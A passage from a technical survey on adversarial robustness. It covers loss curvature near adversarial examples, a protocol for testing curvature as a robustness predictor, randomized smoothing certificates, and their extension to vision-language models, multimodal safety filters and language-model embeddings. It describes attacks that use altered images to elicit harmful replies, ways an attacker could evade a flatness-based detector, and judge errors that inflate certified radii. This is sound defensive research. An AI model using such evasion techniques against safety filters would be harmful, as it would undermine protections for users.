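Curvature can also be low at an input that the model already misclassifies. In the PGD attacks described earlier, sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and fell almost to zero beyond it. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, found this pattern in four types of convolutional network and named the flat region where the model is confidently wrong the "uncanny valley". On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked around the third of ten attack steps. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already had fairly high sharpness, but the attacks again ended in flat regions.

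Adversarial training moved these flat regions farther away. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets against attacks of 1/255 to 8/255 and then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in the attack for networks trained against attacks of up to 5/255 than for an ordinary network, and attacks on networks trained against larger attacks stayed in sharp regions to the end. With 50 steps at 24/255, the attacks reached flat regions in these networks too.

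In the 2025 paper, Walter and colleagues also estimated the measure in four layers before the last one, using 500 images, and found the same rise and fall. In a transformer, the logit term could keep the input-space curvature high at a confident mistake, so input-space curvature may not follow this pattern.

Flatness could help detect attacks, since finished adversarial examples are often flatter than clean images. A single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones with about 92% accuracy. Walter and colleagues call this result preliminary. An attacker who knows the threshold could stop between the boundary and the flat region, at a point where sharpness matches that of a typical clean image.

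### A protocol for testing the prediction

A fair test has to separate curvature from confidence and logit scale, and must use attacks that still work when the loss saturates. The following procedure does this for an image classifier:

1. Divide the logits by the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out images, and take all measurements at that temperature. In the opening example, this gives the same reading for every s.
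2. For each correctly classified test image, record the probability of the correct class, the length of the input gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Also record the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is the lead over each rival class divided by the length of that lead's gradient, taking the smallest result.
3. Repeat the curvature measurement with several steps, from well below 0.05 grey levels up to the size of the attack.
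4. Search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, using several attacks. This is the attacked distance.
5. Group the images into bands of similar confidence, and calculate within each band how well the predicted radius ranks the attacked distances.
6. Compare different models only after this, as a separate test with one data point per model.

The test leaves out misclassified images because their distance to an error is already zero, and including them can be enough to create a correlation. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that the input gradient was much smaller on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images than on misclassified ones, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This is expected because the gradient formula multiplies each logit's gradient by the model's error on that class.

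The confidence bands matter because a network can be steeper at some inputs than at others. Suppose the gradient of the lead has length 1 at image A and length 10 at image B, and the logits are linear around both. If A is 2 from the boundary and B is 1 from it, their leads are 2 and 10 and their curvatures are 0.105 and 0.005, so B looks safer although it is closer to an error. If both images instead have a lead of 2, and hence the same probability of 0.88, then A is 2 from the boundary with a curvature of 0.105 and B is 0.2 from it with a curvature of 10.5, so lower curvature correctly indicates the safer image when confidence is equal.

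Bands should be narrow in the lead rather than the probability. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look similar, but their leads are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second distance is twice the first if the slope is the same.

At least one attack should use logit differences instead of the softmax loss, and at least one should need no gradients. AutoAttack meets both conditions, since one of its attacks maximises a ratio of logit differences, in which s cancels, and another uses random search. It also helps to test the network on adversarial examples made on a copy with smaller logits. These examples would have exposed every scaled network in Walter and colleagues' experiment. If an attack still fails on many images when it can change them without limit, the attack is faulty.

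Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so they can refute a predicted radius more easily than they can confirm it. A single adversarial example inside the radius disproves the prediction for that image.

Curvature would pass the test if four things held:

- Within most confidence bands, images with larger predicted radii have larger attacked distances.
- Few images have adversarial examples inside their predicted radius.
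- The ranking stays about the same across measurement steps and when the attacks become stronger.
- Curvature improves the ranking beyond what the gradient and the linear distance estimate already achieve.

In a two-class ReLU network, the last condition is hard to meet with derivatives at a single point, because the gradient and the probability already determine the curvature there. Measuring curvature over a finite step can add information about kinks.

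The prediction fails if it doesn't correlate with the distance at which attacks succeed among images of similar confidence, because confidence then explains the overall correlation. It also fails if many images have adversarial examples inside their predicted radius, or if the ranking reverses at a different step. If gradient-free attacks succeed at smaller distances than gradient-based ones, gradient masking is the likely cause, and the gradient-based distances can't be used to judge the prediction.

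Neither Nguyen and colleagues' noise experiments nor those on CURE tested curvature in this way.

### Correlations across many models

A measure that ranks images by robustness within one network may still fail to rank networks. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested many proposed predictors across networks, but not the input Hessian. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps in training, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They then measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

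Their main target was the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. An appendix covers test robust accuracy, which is closer to what a curvature reading is supposed to predict. The table gives Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings. The measures use the training images.

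| Measure | τ with test robust accuracy | τ with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input gradient, clean images | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Length of the input gradient, attacked images | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Local Lipschitz constant, estimated with PGD | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Sharpness under random weight changes | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| Sharpness under worst-case weight changes | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Loss on attacked images | −0.58 | −0.78 |

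A τ of −0.17 means that if we pick two of these networks at random, the one with the smaller gradient on clean images has the higher robust accuracy about 59% of the time. For the local Lipschitz constant, which reflects how fast the output can change near an image, the figure is 70%. For the loss on attacked images it is only 79%, even though measuring that loss requires running an attack.

The gradient is a better predictor when measured at attacked images, consistent with the earlier finding that gradient penalties can flatten the loss at clean images but less so nearby. The correlation for clean images also depends on grouping together networks trained in different ways. Among networks trained with the same number of attack steps, the clean-image correlation averaged 0.04, while the correlation for the local Lipschitz constant stayed at −0.40. A curvature reading at the clean image alone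 might have the same weakness, but we cannot tell from Kim and colleagues' data.

Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, which may seem surprising. But a network that has memorised its training images can have a very small gradient there without being robust on new ones. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) similarly distinguishes flatness at the training points from the largest gradient within the attack radius, averaged over all possible inputs. In its experiments, this average grew much faster than the training-point measure during adversarial training, and the gap grew with it. Curvature should therefore be measured on test images.

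Among networks with similar losses on attacked training images, the clean input gradient was still the best predictor of the gap, with an average τ of −0.35. The gradient also consistently predicted the gap in more than 100 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, including transformers, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Robust accuracy was harder to predict than the gap, and linear regressions on the measures fitted it poorly.

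Kim and colleagues warn that pooled correlations can mislead because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, the thickness of the decision boundary predicted the gap well among networks trained with standard adversarial training, but not when they included networks trained with other methods. They also acknowledge that ten-step PGD is a relatively weak attack, so any network with masked gradients would appear more robust than it is.

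Smaller collections of networks can produce much stronger correlations. Stutz and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between weight sharpness and loss on attacked test images, equivalent to a τ of roughly 0.7 if the data are normally distributed. The table includes their measure of sharpness under random weight changes, whose correlation with robust accuracy was only −0.42 across the more varied networks in the later study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and different measures of robustness. Stutz and colleagues also found that smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU made the weights flatter without a clear gain in robustness.

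The curvature of the activation function is also an unreliable guide to robustness. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with adjustable activation functions and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, well above GELU's 0.80, and fell below and above that range. The pattern held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for three methods of adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 for two network sizes. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain.

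Their explanation is that an activation function with too little curvature restricts what the network can represent, while one with too much makes the loss sharper with respect to the weights. They did not measure the input Hessian, so the result doesn't contradict the theory that lower input-space curvature makes a given network more robust. But it means that choosing the flattest activation function is not a sound way to apply that theory.

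### Straight representations

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, also report that lower curvature goes with adversarial robustness, but they measure a different kind of curvature. They feed a video through a network one frame at a time and treat the internal representations of the frames as points on a path. Curvature is the average angle by which this path turns from one frame to the next, so computing it requires no loss, label or second derivative with respect to the input. For example, a linear network's logits have zero curvature with respect to the input, but its representation of a video can still follow a curved path because the pixels do.

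Logit scaling cannot distort this measure, because multiplying every feature by ten leaves the angles unchanged. But consecutive video frames usually differ by far more than an attacker's perturbation, and the changes between them are natural rather than worst-case.

Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter representations than ordinarily trained ones. Among a set of ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more also had higher accuracy under a PGD attack with automatic step sizes. These networks differed mainly in the strength of their adversarial training, which could explain both the straightening and the accuracy. The attack used only the softmax loss, so it is less reliable than the full AutoAttack at exposing gradient masking.

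The link did not hold for other kinds of robust network. VOneNet, whose first layers imitate part of the visual cortex, reportedly resists attacks better than a standard convolutional network. Its later layers still made the path far more curved than it was in the pixels. Adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel, also increased the path's curvature. Harrington and colleagues conclude that straightness comes from adversarial training on suitable tasks rather than from robustness itself.

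## Certifying robustness with Gaussian smoothing

The curvature certificates described earlier need a bound on the network's Hessian, but multiplying bounds layer by layer gives one that is far too loose for deep networks. Gaussian smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the original network (the base classifier) with a smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most common class.

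If an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot change much, whatever the base classifier does at individual points. The overlap also limits curvature. The smoothed probability of a class is the probability that the base classifier returns it under noise. Stein's identities imply that its slope is at most 0.40/σ in any direction and its second derivative is at most 0.48/σ² in size. At σ = 0.5, no Hessian eigenvalue of the smoothed probability exceeds 1.94, even if the base network has many kinks.

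Saturation does not affect the certificate either. Multiplying all logits by 50 flattened the loss and made PGD fail in the previous section, but it leaves every vote unchanged.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the smoothed probability of the most likely class A, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier returns A at every input within an ℓ2 distance of

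R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with p_A. Take two classes and a fixed perturbation δ. The base classifier assigns A to some region that holds a share p_A of the original cloud, and the worst such region holds as little as possible of the shifted cloud. The ratio of the shifted cloud's density to the original's grows steadily in the direction of δ. The worst region therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, added in order until they hold a share p_A of the original cloud. This is a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input. After the shift, the probability of A is

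Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the probability of A from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and one of length 1 can lower it to 0.63.

The worst case is a flat boundary, so the two-class radius is the same expression that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to an error from the error rate under noise. It is only an estimate for the base classifier, and fails if the boundary curves, but it is a proven lower bound for the smoothed classifier. No larger radius can be proven from p_A and p_B alone, because the half-space classifier has those probabilities and changes its prediction just beyond R.

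*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability p is Lipschitz, changing by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. The gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) is the gradient of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the normal density. Among all base classifiers with the same p, the half-space again gives the steepest slope, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, so the gradient of Φ⁻¹(p) has norm at most 1/σ. An attacker can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p) for class A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise it for a rival class by at most the same amount, so the two values cannot meet before ‖δ‖ reaches R.

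The transformation matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. Salman and colleagues also prove a limit of √(2/π)/σ on the slope of p itself. With p_A = 0.99, that limit certifies a radius of only 0.31, compared with 1.16 using the transformation.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Choose σ, and train the base classifier on images with that much noise.
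2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% probability.
5. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

This procedure replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which can make the certified radius smaller than it needs to be. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

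Sampling error costs little when the vote is clear but not unanimous. If 99% of 100,000 samples agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 shrinks by about 0.02. The difficulty is in certifying large radii. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p_A is still only 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Samples | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
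| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with a ResNet-50. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would need more than 1,500 GPU-hours, as *RRISE* (2026) also reports. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per image, and the classifier reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25 while abstaining on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. However, an attacker can cause abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote so close to a tie that a finite sample cannot determine the winning class.

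Step 1, training with noise, is not part of the theorem, which holds for any base classifier. Without it, though, the procedure usually fails to certify the correct class. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the standard procedure at σ = 0.5 certified the correct class at radius zero for 56.5% of ImageNet images with a noise-trained network and 0.4% with an ordinary one.

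### The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network run once on a clean input. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the wrong class fills a ball of radius 10 that begins 0.23 from the image. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost never lands in the ball, so 100,000 samples would almost certainly agree and certify a radius of 0.38. A perturbation of length 0.24 can fool the base network, but the certificate is still correct because the base network classifies most noisy copies of the perturbed image correctly.

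Smoothing moves decision boundaries as well as making them smoother, so it can also bring an error closer to the input. In the case where the correct class fills a ball of radius 100, the base network's boundary is 0.23 from the input, but the smoothed classifier's boundary is about 0.08 away.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the certificate as covering the smoothed classifier, not the original model. Deploying the base network after certification therefore gives no guarantee, and anyone who wants the guarantee in use has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run many forward passes per prediction.

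### Why high-dimensional images are hard

The radius formula does not contain the number of input values d, but d matters for ℓ∞ attacks because the ℓ2 length of a fixed change to every value grows with √d. Changing each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by up to 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ, so covering every such change needs a σ of at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The noise in each value would typically exceed the whole brightness range. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of a brightness level.

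On CIFAR-10, the same calculation for 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and a σ of at least 0.46. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of test images at a radius of 1.75, which covers every change of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks that Qin and colleagues tested withstood the strongest attack in the tests on about half of the images, but without proof that other attacks would fail.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, review proofs that other noise distributions also limit the certifiable radius. For certain families of distributions, the largest certifiable radius in the ℓp norm shrinks like 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. The exponent is zero for ℓ2, so this bound does not shrink with dimension. For ℓ∞, the radius shrinks like 1/√d.

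Higher resolution can compensate for the larger √d if the extra pixels are redundant. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. The large image can therefore tolerate four times the σ, but its √d is also four times as large, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. By this reasoning, recognising a 224 × 224 image at σ = 1.6 is no harder than recognising a 32 × 32 version at σ = 0.23. That is possible for some images, but many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart at that resolution.

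Ettedgui and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the certificate rather than the smoothed classifier. The proof assumes the worst base classifier with the observed vote share, so it does not account for how the actual decision boundary curves. They analysed cone-shaped boundaries, using noise drawn uniformly from a ball. The certificate fell further below the true robustness as the cone became sharper and the dimension increased. In the extreme case, the certified probability of the correct class approached 0 while the true probability approached 1.

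They then looked for signs of this in CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. If the standard certificate is the best possible at an image, the probability of the predicted class must fall as the noise grows. It rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so a better certificate exists for them. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that measuring the votes under many noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true robustness, but in general the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension.

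### What the gradient adds

Measuring the slope of the smoothed probability takes less computation and also gives information about the base classifier. If the slope is less than the maximum for that probability, the base classifier cannot be the worst-case half-space. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* derives the new worst case, a slab of class A between two parallel planes. When the slope is zero, the planes are equally far from the input. The table gives the certified radius at σ = 0.5 for a two-class problem.

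| p_A | From p_A alone | With a gradient known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.29 |

These are the largest possible gains, and they are modest because a zero gradient does not force the errors to spread out evenly in all directions. The gradient can also be zero when half of the errors lie on one side of the input and half on the other, and the attacker then moves towards one half. The certified radius is therefore close to the ordinary one for half the error rate. At p_A = 0.99, halving the error rate adds only about 11% to the radius.

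Sampling error reduces the gain further. The number of samples needed to estimate the gradient's length grows in proportion to d in this method, and with √d in one developed around the same time. On handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels (d = 49), significant improvements required at least 10 million samples per image.

The same paper proposes a variant called dipole smoothing, which classifies noisy copies in opposite pairs, x + ε and x − ε. If both copies in a pair are misclassified, they cannot both lie in the direction of the attack. The number of samples the method needs does not depend explicitly on d. It slightly enlarged the certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with a million samples, and most of the improvement was for images with small radii.

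### Better base classifiers

Larger gains have come from making the base classifier more accurate under noise. Salman and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Their attack averages the probability of the correct class over noise and then takes the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had found the reverse order ineffective. It averages the loss over noise, an objective that favors inputs that fool the base network under most noise samples. On ImageNet, certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and certified prediction) rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably smaller certificates.

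Another approach removes the noise before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, with an existing classifier that had 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. They retrained neither model. The theorem applies to any base classifier, so it covers the two models together. The only adjustment was to find the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noise samples per image.

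| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because sampling cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three rows. More noise allows larger radii to be certified but lowers accuracy at every radius that less noise can certify.

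Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the usual procedure adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that may belong to another class. Even a single step can add false details when the noise is strong, which may explain why the method certified 13.1% of images at a radius of 3, while the best specially trained network certified 23.4%. With fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the method certified 65.5% at a radius of 0.5. Singla and Feizi's curvature certificates had reached 18% to 27% at that radius, for much smaller networks.

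Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one vision transformer to denoise and classify images in a single pass. In pre-training, the model learns to give the same representation to copies of an image with different amounts of noise. It is then fine-tuned with class labels. The next table compares ImageNet results using the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a row.

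| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Lei and colleagues report that their method beats diffusion denoising at every radius, but they compared it with their own rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method, which used a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5. Their method beats the original results only at larger radii. It is faster, though, certifying an image with 100,000 samples in 1 minute 41 seconds, while denoising took 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000.

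Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, showed how to certify a full multi-step denoising process that adapts to each image. They treat every denoising step as a separate noisy measurement and add up how much an attacker could influence each one. This improved certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

### Cheaper certificates

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its radii on held-out data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates that need less computation, but their guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over inputs and not for each input. These guarantees are weaker than that of Cohen and colleagues' certificate, whose 99.9% confidence applies to any input someone chooses to test.

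Lin and colleagues avoid the noisy forward passes by approximating the network's features as a linear function of the input. They derive the resulting distribution of the logits and sample from an approximation to it. The method takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. For a network trained without noise, they report 67.0% certified accuracy at radius zero and 58.2% at radius 0.5.

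These figures are hard to accept as certificates. For networks trained without noise, actual sampling at the same σ = 0.5 certified only 0.4% of images at radius zero. The correct class therefore almost never has a provable majority in the true vote, although the calculation usually gives it one. Lin and colleagues' theorem limits the error from approximating the distribution of the logits, but not from treating the network as linear. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes each pixel value by about 127 grey levels, while the image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested typically left their linear regime within a third of a grey level. The method therefore relies on the low-curvature assumption that smoothing was meant to avoid, at noise levels where that assumption fails.

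### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. Noisy copies of an image rarely produce identical replies, but counting votes requires a fixed set of classes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by passing each reply to a judge, usually another language model. The judge can label replies as harmful or harmless, match them to a fixed list of robot commands, or group those that mean the same. They add noise only to the image. If the judge labels most replies harmless, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can reverse the majority.

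Judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge errs at a rate e in both directions, and q is the share of replies that it calls harmless. The true share is then

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.94, so the judge's errors make the model look less robust than it is. Seferis and colleagues prove that using q uncorrected is safe when q is above one half and the error rate is below one half.

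That conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. A judge that misses 20% of harmful replies but never flags a harmless one will label 68% of replies harmless when only 60% are, which makes the certified radius too large. The certificate would still be valid for the judge's verdict, but not for actual harmfulness.

A majority verdict of "harmless" also doesn't guarantee that any single reply is safe. If 90% of noisy replies are harmless, a user who receives just one could still get a harmful one. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that in the harmfulness setting the certified system returns a verdict instead of the model's text. The version that groups equivalent replies can return a representative reply from the largest group.

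Generating 100,000 replies per image would be impractical, but Seferis and colleagues show that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with little loss in certified radius. The loss depends on how strongly the samples agree. If 90% agree, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about 12%, and going to 100 shrinks it by about 40%. If all agree, going to 1,000 samples lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 3.8σ to 2.5σ. The team tested the approach on current models against attacks that use altered images to elicit harmful replies. The certificate does not cover changes to the prompt.

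### Images and text together

An attacker may change the prompt and the image at once, and a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be offensive together. Certificates exist for text alone, but combining one with an image certificate is not valid.

Suppose a safety filter flags an input containing text and an image as unsafe with a smoothed probability of 0.80, and the threshold is one half. The text noise hides the word under attack 80% of the time, so changing that word can lower the probability to 0.60 at worst. With Gaussian image noise of σ = 0.5, an image change of length 0.3 can also lower it to 0.60 at worst. Either change alone leaves the verdict intact, but together they can lower the probability to 0.42, which reverses it. In this worst case, many of the noisy inputs that the filter correctly flags with the word hidden are so close to the decision boundary that the image change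 pushes them across it.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, compute this joint worst case exactly. As in Cohen and colleagues' proof, the worst classifier accepts the points whose probability grows least under the attack. That growth is now the product of a factor for the text and one for the image. For a given change, the certificate comes from finding a single threshold t at which the accepted points have total probability p_A:

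Σ p(z) Φ((r²/2 + σ²(ln t − ln γ(z)))/(σr)) = p_A

The sum runs over the noisy versions z of the text. p(z) is the probability of each version, γ(z) is the factor by which the attack changes that probability, and r is the length of the image change. The left-hand side increases with t, so a simple search finds the threshold. Evaluating the accepted points under the attacked noise gives the lowest possible probability for that text change, and the certificate takes the minimum over all allowed text changes.

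A filter can also use a threshold below one half, which increases the certified radius but flags more harmless inputs. For example, when only the image changes, σ = 0.5 and the unsafe probability is 0.99, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.10 increases the radius from 1.16 to 1.80.

Delattre and colleagues tested their certificate on hateful memes whose image and text each looked safe alone. They compared it with an existing type of multimodal certificate, which classifies random subsets of the words and pixels. The older method certified none of these memes, because taking subsets lowered the unsafe probability below the threshold no matter how much of the input they kept.

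## Applying the measurements to language models

A language model splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a fixed vector of a few thousand numbers, called its embedding. Everything after that step is differentiable, so the loss has a gradient and a Hessian with respect to the embeddings, and the formulas from earlier sections apply unchanged. But a predicted radius is only useful if the attacker can make changes that small, if the loss rises when the model misbehaves, and if nearby inputs should get the same answer. Images meet these conditions fairly well, but text doesn't fully meet any of them.

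### Replacing a token is a long step

The smallest change to a text, swapping one token for another, moves the input by an amount that depends on the length of the embeddings. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of three models and reported the ratio of the noise's length to the embeddings' length. Those ratios imply that a typical token embedding has a length of about 0.76 in Llama-2-7B, 0.45 in Llama-3-8B and 0.14 in Mistral-7B. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, so swapping one token for an unrelated one moves the input by roughly 1.07, 0.64 and 0.19 in these models, respectively.

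In the earlier example with a gradient of length 1, the quadratic formula gave a radius of 0.23 at a curvature of 10 and 0.50 at zero curvature. In Llama-3-8B, both radii are shorter than the distance a typical token swap moves the embedding, so the region within either radius contains hardly any other text. The model could be fragile at a distance of 0.3 from every token, and an attacker might still have no text that exploits this. The loss could also be flat around a token and rise sharply before the next one.

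The local expansion is also unlikely to hold over such a distance. The image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested typically stopped behaving linearly after a change of about 0.15 grey levels, or roughly 0.1% of an average photograph's norm. Swapping one token in a 100-token prompt changes the prompt's embeddings by about 14% of their norm. If language models behaved like those encoders, a single swap would be more than 100 times too large for the linear approximation. No published study appears to have made this measurement for a language model's embeddings, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

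Discreteness can also help the defender, because the most sharply curved direction may not lead to any token. If the steps from one token to 128,000 others pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the step closest to the top eigenvector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it, and the curvature along that step would be about 0.5% of the largest eigenvalue. Real embeddings are not random and an attacker can change several tokens at once, so the true share could be much higher. Still, the largest eigenvalue can overstate the curvature available to an attacker, as well as understate the danger farther away.

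### The loss on one reply and the harm

For a language model, the softmax loss is usually the sum of the losses on each token of one fixed reply, but an attacker will accept any harmful reply. Suppose a model could give 1,000 differently worded harmful answers, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance of a harmful answer is 10%, but the loss on any one of them is 9.2. If the loss is measured on one of these answers, an attack that shifts probability from that answer to another raises the measured loss and leaves the chance of harm unchanged.

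Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that likelihood and task success responded very differently to perturbation, although they perturbed weights instead of inputs. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in random directions and measured how many answers were still correct or safe. The coding score stayed on a plateau at first, with 0.88 without noise and 0.86 at a noise scale of 0.002, then fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. On the plateau, the wording of the answers often changed while the final result stayed correct. Measured by likelihood, the model changed smoothly, with no plateau.

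A score that stays constant and then collapses has no curvature within the plateau, so derivatives taken there cannot show where the collapse begins. The likelihood has informative derivatives, but it can change considerably without affecting whether the answer is right.

Summing the loss over a whole reply also mixes the tokens that matter with many that don't. Liew and colleagues, who score answers to detect factual errors, restricted their loss to the named entity in each answer, such as a film director's name. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Llama-2-7B on real Google questions, using every token of the answer lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.61. The equivalent for safety would be the tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies, but nobody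 can list those for replies the model has not written yet.

### Distance and meaning

"How do I reset my password?" and "What are the steps for changing a forgotten password?" ask almost the same thing but share few tokens. If two such sentences differ by ten token swaps, each of length 0.64, the distance between them is about 2. Inserting one word can move the input even farther, because every later token shifts by one position and no longer lines up with its counterpart. Yet replacing "safe" with "dangerous" can reverse the meaning of a question with only one swap.

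A radius large enough to cover paraphrases also covers prompts that should get a different answer, so low sensitivity across that whole region would be a defect. Researchers can usually assume that changing an image by a few brightness levels doesn't change its correct label. For text, they have to decide separately which changes preserve meaning, and most work on word substitution uses fixed lists of synonyms.

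### Penalising slope and curvature in text classifiers

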